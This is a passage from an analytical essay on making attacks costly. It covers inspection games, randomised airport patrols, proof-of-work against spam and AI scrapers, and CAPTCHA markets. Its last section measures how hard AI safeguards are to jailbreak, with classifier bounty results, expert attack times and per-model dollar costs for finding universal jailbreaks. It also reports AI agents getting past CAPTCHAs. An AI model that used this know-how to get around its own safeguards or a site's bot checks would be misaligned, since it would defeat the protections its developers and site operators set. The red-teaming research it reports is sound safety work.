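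Commitment is also weaker when the checks can run out. Von Stengel extends a game by Dresher in which an inspector has to spread a few inspections over a longer period and the other side can count them. One application is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts. In a simple case there are three nights, one inspection and one intended theft, with a penalty as large as the gain. The inspector's best plan is to give the first night a 25% chance of inspection, the second 25% and the third 50%. The last night's chance is higher because a thief can wait until the inspection is over and then steal safely.

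Even under the inspector's best plan, this thief expects half the gain. If the inspector has committed to that plan, the thief stays honest until the visit. Half the time, the visit comes on one of the first two nights, and the thief steals afterwards. A patient attacker can therefore profit against a defender with a small, countable number of checks, even if each check is perfect. As long as the penalty is proportional to the gain, though, the inspector's best plan stays the same however many thefts the thief intends, and whether or not the inspector knows about those that have already succeeded.

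### What people do in experiments

Rauhut and Junker tested Tsebelis's prediction on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect the first. A thief gained 5 points and kept them even if caught. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. With these payoffs, theft should have stayed at 50% under both penalties, while inspections should have dropped from 83% under the lower penalty to 20% under the higher one.

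In the sessions that began with the mild penalty, theft and inspection both fell when the penalty rose. The typical theft rate went from 54–66% to 33–46%, and the typical inspection rate from 48–56% to 31–40%. The heavier penalty did deter theft. The inspectors also relaxed, as Tsebelis would expect, but much less than the theory predicts.

Rauhut and Junker argue that people's reasoning is too limited to reach the equilibrium. In their simulations, players who went by the average of their own experience reached the predicted rates on average, but with large swings. When they made part of each decision random, the swings faded and penalties began to deter. The version that best matched the human players was about half random, so it describes their behaviour but explains little of it. A simpler possibility is that 15 rounds at each penalty level were too few for the inspectors to notice that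 theft had fallen and adjust. If so, a heavier penalty would work for a while, but Tsebelis's result could still hold in the long run.

An experiment that changed the inspectors' incentives instead had a similar result. In theory, a bigger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft without increasing inspections, because potential thieves anticipate the change. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this on 200 people and found less theft, as predicted, but also more inspections, because people respond to their own incentives as well as their opponent's.

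Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, found that enforcers did the opposite of what Tsebelis predicted. Their 675 participants played once, in groups of three. One member could take about €9 meant for the German Red Cross, and another, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%. Higher probabilities cost more. Enforcers chose higher probabilities when sanctions were heavier if a participant had set the sanction, but not if a computer had drawn it at random.

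This is only a loose test of the theory. The enforcers gained no money by catching anyone, so they weren't weighing the cost of a check against a loss of their own. Heavy sanctions were also rare, and only four of the 151 groups that could choose a sanction chose the heaviest. The results for potential takers, who saw the sanction but not the detection probability, are more useful. About a third expected more checking with heavier sanctions and about a third expected less, so their average estimate hardly changed. Heavier sanctions still reduced taking, but a defender who has increased checking can't rely on attackers to infer this from the penalty.

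### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling police checkpoints by a weighted lottery. Software called ARMOR, developed by researchers at the University of Southern California, chose which roads into the airport would get a checkpoint and when. From November, it also assigned police dogs to the eight terminals.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that under the earlier routine, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it through the same sequence of roads repeatedly. Anyone who watched for long enough could predict which roads would have no checkpoint on a given day. Asking officers to vary the order themselves would not have helped much, because people are bad at producing random sequences.

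Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, modelled the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a reply. In their small example, the leader gets 2 points if both sides move at once, but 3.5 by committing to a coin toss between two moves, because the follower then prefers a different reply. At the airport, the police lead and the attacker follows. The model assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know the odds of a checkpoint on each road, but can't know the result of today's draw. Publicising the scheme therefore does no harm, as with LoJack in American cities.

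The police don't know which type of attacker they will face, so the model includes several, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals, each with an estimated likelihood. Each combination of checkpoint and attack is given two numbers, one for how good the outcome is for the police and one for how good it is for the attacker. These depend on what the road leads to, the attacker's skill, and the traffic, since officers are more likely to miss a car when traffic is heavy. A terrorist may gain publicity even from a failed attack, so the two numbers aren't exact opposites.

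The program then finds the odds that give the police the best average outcome, assuming that each type of attacker responds to those odds by choosing its most attractive target or staying away. The calculation is large, with 784 possible assignments for the dogs alone, but the software could handle four types of attacker in under 80 seconds.

Pita and colleagues give an example of placing two checkpoints on three roads, A, B and C, where C matters much less than the others. The program might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B would each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and road C 30%. The program draws one of the three combinations at random and shows it to the police. Officers can overrule the draw if they have a tip about a particular road. The program warns them if their change goes strongly against the calculated odds, since frequent changes would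 undo the benefit of the calculation.

The warehouse formula shows why the chance of a patrol should differ between targets. Suppose an attack on one terminal is worth $100 to the attacker and an attack on another $40, with an effort cost of $10 and a sanction of $200. Deterrence then requires a 30% chance of a patrol at the first terminal but only 12.5% at the second. One dog can cover both in 42.5% of its working time. If it had to visit the two terminals equally often, it would need 60%.

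### Did ARMOR work?

In Pita and colleagues' calculations, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six dogs assigned to terminals with equal odds. The comparison heavily favoured ARMOR, because they scored both schedules with the same model that ARMOR uses to find its optimum. Still, the size of the gap suggests that weighting the odds matters a good deal if the experts' estimates are roughly right. Some schedules were also insensitive to those estimates. With one checkpoint or three, the odds didn't change even when the researchers quadrupled the damage from every successful attack.

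Laboratory experiments tested the model's assumption that attackers reason well. Volunteers played a game for real money in which they tried to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's type of schedule did better against them than guarding every target with equal odds in every version of the game, whether or not the volunteers could see the defender's odds. Taylor and colleagues caution that such volunteers differ from real attackers.

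The evidence from the airport itself is thin. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, including one car with 16 handguns and several rifles. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues add in *Security Applications* that police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed guns after ARMOR was introduced. But a bigger security budget had meanwhile paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one, which would probably have raised arrests under any schedule. Arrests are also an ambiguous measure, since a checkpoint that deterred people from bringing guns would find fewer of them, and a driver with a gun in the car may not have been planning an attack.

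Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) noted that the airport had seen no terrorist incident since ARMOR began, but that it was hard to credit the software for something that hadn't happened. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that a few months without one would be likely even without ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, concede that nobody can directly measure how many attacks it deterred. Researchers could test the system by switching it on and off on different days, but Taylor and colleagues consider that impractical at best and unethical at worst. The Minneapolis patrol experiment could randomise because its researchers counted ordinary crimes, which happen every day.

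So there is good reason to think that ARMOR improved on a rota that anyone could memorise, but little evidence of how much safer it made the airport. Other agencies thought it promising enough to try related systems. The US air marshals began piloting one in October 2009, and the Transportation Security Administration was testing another. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) ranks these systems among the most successful practical uses of game theory, though its co-author Milind Tambe helped to build ARMOR.

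A patrol schedule helps only if officers are at their assigned posts. In 2013, a gunman killed a security screener at the airport minutes after the two armed officers assigned to the area had left for breaks without telling the dispatcher, Security Magazine reported.

### Red teams as players

A red-team exercise puts a Stackelberg game into practice. The organisers set up the defence, then the testers, acting as the follower, study it and choose the attack that looks most promising. Nobody has to list the possible attacks in advance, so testers can find a weakness the designers never thought of, whereas ARMOR's software could only evaluate attacks that somebody had entered.

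Taylor and colleagues value this realism but see practical problems at an airport. Organisers have to warn some guards for the testers' safety and often can't repeat the exercise, and a single attempt may be unrepresentative. These problems are smaller when the target is an AI model, which testers can attack thousands of times without danger to themselves.

The testers' incentives are a problem in either setting. A thief who gets caught may go to prison, but a tester who gets caught is still paid, so S is zero for the tester. In one of ARMOR's simulations, a second checkpoint made one of the two types of attacker give up on the airport. A red team can't produce that result, because its members have a contract to attack. It can measure how much effort an attack takes and how often the defender notices, but not how many people would have been deterred.

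Testing a defence without any sanction for being caught can make it look worse than it is. Take the earlier example of an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 unnoticed tries, against a defender who notices one try in 100. Testers who carry on after each catch have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, while an attacker who has to stop at the first catch has the 9% chance worked out earlier.

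Testing with a fixed number of tries can make the same defence look better than it is. Testers limited to 200 tries have an 18% chance of success, so they will probably report that the defence held. But an attacker who keeps replacing banned accounts will eventually get through.

Organisers can partly correct for the missing sanction. They can record every attempt the defender noticed and work out how the exercise would have ended if the first catch had stopped it. They can also reduce a tester's bonus for each catch, although that is a much milder penalty than prison. The limited budget is harder to correct for. If 200 independent tries all fail, the organisers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1.5% per try. At that rate, a persistent attacker would need about 67 tries on average to succeed.

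## Charging computers for access: email spam and web scraping

A defender can deter bulk use without monitoring anyone by charging everyone a small fee for each email or web page. At a hundredth of a cent per email, someone who sends one won't notice the fee, but someone who sends ten million will owe $1,000. At the right price, bulk senders give up and the defender never has to identify them. Few people want to pay money for each email or page, though, so most proposals require computing time instead.

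### How a computer pays

*Proof of work* is a puzzle that takes a computer a long time to solve but almost no time to check. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes its use against email spam and against floods of connections. To defend against a flood, the server sends each visitor a puzzle and sets aside memory for the connection only after verifying the answer.

The usual puzzle relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of zeros and ones that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Suppose Bob wants to email Alice. His computer takes a line of text containing her address and the date, adds a number to the end and hashes the result. It keeps changing the number until the hash starts with 20 zeros, then attaches the line to the email as a stamp. Nobody knows a faster way to find a number that works, but Alice's computer can check the stamp with a single hash.

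Each digit of the hash is equally likely to be zero or one, so a try succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, and Bob needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average. About one sender in 20 needs more than three times that number. Requiring 21 zeros instead of 20 would double Bob's work without adding to Alice's.

Computing a million hashes now takes very little work. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, assumes that an ordinary program computes about 50 million hashes a second and a script in a web browser about half a million. The 20-zero puzzle then takes the program 0.02 seconds and the browser two seconds. If a machine that runs the program at this speed rents for 20 cents an hour, a dollar buys about 860,000 solutions. The difference in speed is a problem for the defender because honest visitors to a website use the browser.

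### Stamps for email

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed reducing junk email by requiring the sender's computer to do a small computation for each message. Their scheme needed a central authority with a secret key. Adam Back independently invented Hashcash, which needs no such authority. The sender's computer does the work to produce a stamp for each email. The stamp includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse it for other recipients or save it for next year.

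Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. A $500 machine that lasts 1,000 days costs 50 cents a day, and electricity and an internet connection add another 50 cents. A spammer who runs 100 machines and wants a profit of $100 a day needs another dollar from each, so every machine has to bring in $2 a day.

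Spammers at the time charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per email, but they had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. Roughly one spam email in 33,000 led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents an advertiser would pay about $33 per customer. A seller of fake medicine could afford this if the medicine sold for $59.95 and cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per email, a machine that needs to earn $2 a day to break even can do so by sending 2,000 emails. Spam therefore becomes unprofitable only if each email takes the machine at least 1/2,000 of a day, or 43 seconds.

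However, many spammers used viruses to take over other people's computers instead of buying their own, and a hijacked machine could solve puzzles in the background without its owner noticing. Spammers sent about 47 billion emails a day, and honest users sent 25 billion. If spammers had a million hijacked machines, cutting spam to 1% of honest email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that took 346 seconds to solve.

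| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Computing time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest customers who would sometimes hit the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

Both limits are well above the 60 or so emails a day that the average honest machine sent, apart from mailing lists. But honest people may own slow computers, and many switch them on just before sending a batch of email, whereas a spammer's machine runs all night. Laurie and Clayton compared the limits with one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, which gave the percentages in the last row. They concluded that requiring the same amount of computation for every email wasn't viable. Honest senders' needs and spammers' capacity differed by only a factor of four or eight, when they would have wanted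 a gap of many orders of magnitude.

Faster computers don't make the scheme workable, because they let spammers solve a given puzzle sooner. The defender then has to make the puzzle harder until it again takes 43 or 346 seconds, and honest senders with old laptops wait longer than before. CircleID reports that Dwork herself agreed that hijacked machines made proof of work unusable for email.

### Different prices for different senders

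The obvious fix is to require more computation from spammers than from everyone else. Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed combining the puzzle with a record of each sender's behaviour. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) describes a version in which newcomers must solve hard puzzles at first, then easier ones once they have sent a few emails that nobody flags as spam. If a spam filter later catches them, they must solve hard puzzles again for a set period.

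New senders have to start with the higher computation requirement because a spammer could otherwise escape a bad record by changing address. This is less unfair than it sounds, since the figures Liu cites show that about 30% of email came from previously unseen addresses and more than 95% of that email was malicious.

Liu simulated the scheme with a filter that recognises 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email. Spammers had to compute for an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders for 52 seconds. Liu considered 52 seconds acceptable, but it is longer than the uniform 43-second computation that Laurie and Clayton had already found too long for some honest users. Someone who sends 60 honest emails a day would also have a 45% chance each day of having at least one wrongly flagged.

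The scheme works only because a filter detects spam. In the terms used earlier, the harder puzzle is a sanction, which the defender can impose on an anonymous sender without a court. But a defender with a filter that good hardly needs the puzzle. If the filter just deleted the spam it recognised, about 470 million of the 47 billion daily spam emails would get through. That is just under 2% of the volume of honest email, compared with Laurie and Clayton's target of 1%.

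A puzzle can still reduce the harm from a filter's mistakes. Gardner-Stephen proposed in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* that puzzles be required only for email that a filter already suspects, so that an honest sender can spend a few minutes of computing time instead of losing the message. Back was using Hashcash in a similar way in 2004, to reduce the number of honest emails his filter rejected, and didn't require a stamp from everyone. Laurie (2004) granted in *Proof-of-work analysis* that requiring a puzzle only for a sender's first email to a recipient might change the calculation, but expected it to add many complications.

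### Anubis

Proof of work for email was never widely adopted, but the idea returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. Xe Iaso launched a free program called Anubis in January 2025. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported that Anubis had been downloaded nearly 200,000 times and that UNESCO was among its users.

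Anubis sends a new visitor's browser a puzzle before letting it into a website. A correct answer gives the browser a pass that normally lasts a week. The difficulty is the number of zeros the hash must start with when written in base 16, where each digit represents four bits. The default difficulty of 4 therefore requires 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 hashes on average. Difficulty 5 takes about a million, the same as Bob's stamp.

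Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, estimated how much computing time a scraper would need to get into every website that used the Anubis project. He took the 11,508 people who had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of websites. A cloud computer that Google offers free of charge could earn passes to all of them in about six minutes, and the passes would last a week. Companies that train AI models own data centres, so he saw little point in requiring computing time from them.

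His estimate assumes one pass per site. Many scrapers avoid detection by spreading their requests over huge numbers of internet addresses, often through home internet connections. A website operator who goes by Symbiote reported over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, and another commenter pointed out that each address would need its own pass. Even so, Ormandy's free machine could earn 500,000 passes in under four and a half hours. Hiding this way increases the computation a scraper needs, but the total is still tiny because each pass takes so little.

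Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested Anubis with 12 programs early in 2026. It stopped the three simplest, which download pages without running the scripts in them, but none of the three tools that operate a real browser or the six AI agents. The simple scrapers failed because they lacked the software to attempt its puzzle, not because the puzzle took too much computing time. In that test, Anubis worked only as a crude detector of primitive scrapers.

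Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the page that visitors see while they wait, calls Anubis a compromise and a "placeholder". It is meant to give its developers time to find ways of recognising automated browsers, for example by how they draw fonts, so that most honest visitors never see a puzzle.

### What scrapers cost the Linux kernel's website

Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run kernel.org, the website that hosts the Linux source code, announced in April 2025 that the site would start with Anubis at difficulty 4. By August, he had evidence that scrapers were solving difficulty 5, and he thought that only extremely patient people would put up with difficulty 6. At Zakaria's speeds, difficulty 6 takes a browser about 34 seconds and an ordinary program a third of a second.

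Anubis still blocks a lot of traffic. Borisov, in *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests*, reports that the site's code browser gets about 6 million requests a day and that Anubis blocks about two-thirds of them. Ryabitsev posted a lower estimate during a surge in scraping, of about 45% for Anubis and some analysis of requests combined. The scrapers that get through keep at least 14 of the site's 90 processor cores busy. If none were blocked, scrapers would use about 42 cores in total, so Anubis may be saving the site a third of its computing power. This saving is the best argument for Anubis, and it holds even if the computation Anubis requires never deters a scraper. The argument will weaken, though, as more scrapers become able to run scripts.

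The same figures allow a rough comparison of each side's computing effort. Fourteen cores serving about 2 million pages a day use about 0.6 seconds of processor time per page. Ryabitsev says a scraper's address typically makes three or four requests and never returns, so one pass covers three or four pages.

| At difficulty 5 | Processor time per pass | Processor time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Scraper that solves the puzzle with an ordinary program | 0.02 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
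| Scraper that solves it in a browser | 2 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Person who reads one page | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| kernel.org | One hash to check the answer | 0.6 seconds |

A scraper that solves the puzzles with an efficient program pays about a hundredth of what its visit costs the site, while one that uses a browser pays about as much as the site does. Nobody outside the scraping operations knows which is more common. Ryabitsev thinks scrapers may send the puzzles to a central group of faster machines. If they instead use hijacked home devices, they pay nothing, like the spammers Laurie and Clayton described.

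The burden is heaviest for a person who reads a single page, who also waits five to 15 seconds, by Zakaria's estimate. If people solve 10 million Anubis puzzles a day and wait two seconds for each, together they spend about 230 years waiting every year. Visitors whose browsers don't run scripts, including some who use screen readers, can't get in. But Zakaria had an AI assistant write a program that solves the puzzle.

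Ryabitsev can often tell from an address's requests that it belonged to a scraper, but by then the scraper has stopped using it. Checks that work on the first request are more promising. Fayolle and colleagues could distinguish all six AI agents they tested from human visitors by technical details of their connections and browsers, and the agents' features for avoiding detection often made them easier to spot. Ryabitsev expects to try such checks but calls the contest with scrapers "a losing game".

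Kernel.org is also considering offering fewer pages to scrape and restricting the most demanding requests from anonymous visitors. Anyone can already download the complete Linux source code and its history in one go, which uses much less of the site's resources than serving 1.48 million recorded changes as separate web pages. Scrapers request the pages anyway, and Willison (2026) quotes Ryabitsev's complaint that serving the scrapers takes more computing than all legitimate use of the site. The change would neither increase the computing required of scrapers nor improve detection, but it would limit the damage whether or not scrapers have enough computing power to solve the puzzle.

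### Who does the waiting?

Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025) make a much stronger claim for added cost in *Security Without Detection*. They designed a defence for small internet-connected devices, such as sensors, that can't run a large detection program. They calculated that attackers' costs were between 174 and 521 times the defender's in four kinds of test attack.

The defence combines four burdens. Each request needs a proof of work, and some of the resources the attacker finds are decoys. Failures bring delays that double each time, and padded replies use up the attacker's bandwidth. The attacker's total cost is

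N(1 + ρ)(2^(d−1)h + δV)γ

where N is the number of attempts, ρ the number of decoys per real resource, d the difficulty of the puzzle in bits, h the price of one hash, δ the delay, V the value of the attacker's time and γ the increase from padding.

In the worked example, an attacker makes 10,000 attempts, which decoys increase to 13,000. Each attempt requires solving a 20-bit puzzle and waiting eight seconds, and the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour. Singh and colleagues leave out the padding and calculate a total cost of about $147, of which waiting accounts for $144 (98%) and computing for $3.20.

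The arithmetic is wrong, but correcting it strengthens the point. The original inputs give $1,444 for waiting and $0.32 for computing. The formula also uses half the average number of hashes for a 20-bit puzzle, so computing should cost $0.64, or $0.96 with padding. Even these corrected figures are generous to the defence, because the price per hash amounts to renting the fast machine in Zakaria's example for about $8.50 an hour.

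The whole result therefore depends on valuing the attacker's time at $50 an hour. That makes sense for a person who watches the screen for 29 hours, the total delay in the example, but a program can wait on many connections at once at almost no cost. If waiting is free, the attacker pays between $0.64 and $0.96. In the password-guessing test, which also put the attacker's cost at $147, the defender paid $0.82, so free waiting would cut the defender's advantage from 179:1 to roughly 1:1. Singh and colleagues tested how the ratio changes when the attacker's time is worth $5 or $1 an hour, but didn't try zero.

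In Singh and colleagues' procedure for handling requests, the delay applies only when a visitor gets the puzzle wrong. Even a person might therefore not have to wait, and an attacker whose computer solves every puzzle correctly is never delayed.

The system also relies on recognising devices more than its title suggests. Trusted devices present a certificate and skip the puzzle, while the puzzle's difficulty for other devices depends on a reputation score, much as in Liu's scheme for email. Without these exceptions, honest devices would have to solve the same puzzles as attackers.

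In tests, the defence slowed attacks. Password guessing took 32 times as long, and its success rate fell from 100% to 62%. But the defence slowed an attacker who adapted to it by a factor of only 4.2. In another test, which used recorded traffic from real malware, the defence combined with a detection program stopped 94% of attacks, compared with 67% for the detection program alone. Recorded traffic can't adapt, so a live attacker would probably do better. Singh and colleagues accept that against states and other attackers with very large budgets, the delays mainly give the defender more time to notice the attack. That seems the best use for delays against patient programs too, provided someone is monitoring for attacks.

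### The market price of a CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA requires human attention instead of computing time. The visitor must read distorted letters or pick out pictures of buses, tasks meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Attackers responded by hiring people. Fayolle and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", where poorly paid workers solve the tests for bots.

Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found CAPTCHA-solving services that charged as little as $1 per thousand solutions. At that price, an attacker never has to pay more than 0.1 cents to get past a test, however frustrating it would be to solve in person. An honest visitor who spends ten seconds on the same test, and whose time is worth $18 an hour, loses five cents' worth of time, which is 50 times as much.

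The market price for solving CAPTCHAs at least gives the defender a reliable measure of the attacker's cost, which most defences based on effort lack. If a spammer can send 1,000 messages from a new email account protected by one CAPTCHA, the CAPTCHA adds only 0.0001 cents to the cost of each message, a fiftieth of the 0.005 cents that spammers charged in 2004. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every message would add 0.1 cents, 20 times that price, but honest users would have to solve them too.

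Making a CAPTCHA harder may raise the workers' price a little, but a site can't control how little they will accept or the price of software that does the same job. The CAPTCHA that Fayolle and colleagues tested most thoroughly stopped nearly every tool in early 2026, but three AI agents, OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Agent, solved it by clicking the button as a person would. Once running an agent for a few seconds costs less than hiring a worker, the most a CAPTCHA can cost an attacker per solve falls to the agent's price.

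## Jailbreak tests: measuring safeguards in hours and dollars

A website can estimate what its CAPTCHAs cost an attacker from the going rate for solving them. AI companies have no such market, so they pay people to break their safeguards and report how long it took, much as safes are rated by how many minutes they withstand a burglar's tools.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. One forbidden answer is rarely enough to do serious harm, since a process such as making a chemical weapon has many steps and an amateur would need help with most of them. Testers therefore look mainly for a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a given field.

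### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and on harmless ones paired with helpful answers, until it can usually tell them apart. The training is less reliable when a request looks different from the training examples, and jailbreaks exploit this.

A *classifier* is a separate program that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the user's request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off mid-sentence. Each blocks the text if its estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, so a claim about how hard a system is to break means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses.

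*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects that might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, the company can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

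On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's testers, a model with refusal training alone gave a harmful answer 14% of the time, hardly better than the 16% for a model with no safety training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demo

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by these classifiers, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single technique that got answers to all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No technique got answers to all ten questions. Nine of the 113 reports got answers to more than six, but when graders required full detail, no report got more than five.

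The headline figure for this test is "over 3,000" hours. Sharma and colleagues' best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs and adjusted it using the hours testers reported, which may be exaggerated.

If every hour of work had the same small chance of success, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would give 95% confidence only that finding one takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. The money on offer also limited the effort. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour worked, and an attacker who valued the answers more would have reason to keep trying.

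The version that the bounty hunters attacked was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of machine-generated attacks from 86% to under 5%. But the bounty hunters spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version and never attacked the improved one.

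In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The web page that announced the demo, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

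With only one success, and still assuming equal chances, the true average could be anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours. The chances weren't equal, though. The winners were a team of two in a week-long contest, so they must have put in less than a tenth of the 3,700 hours. Most of the total came from people who failed, and a skilled attacker doesn't have to put in those hours too.

The demo was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out.

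### The second generation of classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the question. A first check screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. This check takes very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing. The system refused 0.05% of real requests and needed 3.5% of the extra computing that the older type used. If the older type added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as Sharma and colleagues estimated, the new one adds less than 1%.

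Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the safeguard over about 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions. It took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a universal jailbreak.

On the older type of system, testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four were universal and took an average of 27 hours each to discover. In the 2025 bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, but the version tested there refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The version in this later test refused less than 0.1%, and the attackers had had longer to learn, which may explain the different results.

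The successor is probably stronger, though part of the difference may be luck. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of yielding one or none.

Skill and tools also affect the results. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. A company relying on the bounty alone would have overestimated its system's safety.

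### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack AI companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and over seven hours for the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the increase in time a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

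The ratio compares two different kinds of work. The expert found and applied a publicly known attack on the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. If somebody published the new attack, the next person might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. Seven hours is also a short time in absolute terms, and costs $1,400 at $200 an hour.

The Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". He says one model took about five hours to break for biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful ones. Among recent models from different companies, he reports times from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies also says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. A rating in hours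 can therefore go out of date even if the safeguard stays the same.

More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated a price in dollars because hours are hard to compare between testers with different skills. They collected 67 building blocks that can be combined in more than 100 million ways, most adapted from public jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The tests covered chemical, biological, explosive and cyber threats, with radiological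 and nuclear threats grouped as a fifth field.

The price is for an imaginary attacker who works through the random combinations one at a time and wants to waste as little money as possible. Each combination first gets a cheap screening on eight harmful requests. If it works on at least four, the attacker tries it on 95 more, and stops at the first combination that works on at least 75% of the full set. The expected cost is roughly

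price per query × (8 + 95s) × n

where s is the share of combinations that pass the screening and n the average number that the attacker has to go through to find a universal one. Timm and colleagues increase the estimate when the successful combinations closely resemble one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to stumble on than ten different ideas.

For example, suppose a query costs 10 cents, one combination in ten passes the screening, and one in 20 is universal. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, and the attacker tries 20 of them, so the jailbreak takes 350 queries and costs $35.

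| Model tested in July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each field |

The first two prices are for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five fields. An attacker interested in a particular field would pay more, with a median of $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Those medians assume the attacker screens combinations first. Giving every combination the full test would raise them to $925 and about $3,300.

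The price also depends on what the attacker already knows. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so an attacker with that expertise would probably pay less than $58. Anyone without FAR.AI's software would first have to build or obtain it, which the price doesn't include. Timm and colleagues say their figures are better for comparing models than as absolute prices.

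A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. The dollar price doesn't include this loss, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

### Why a lower bound isn't a guarantee

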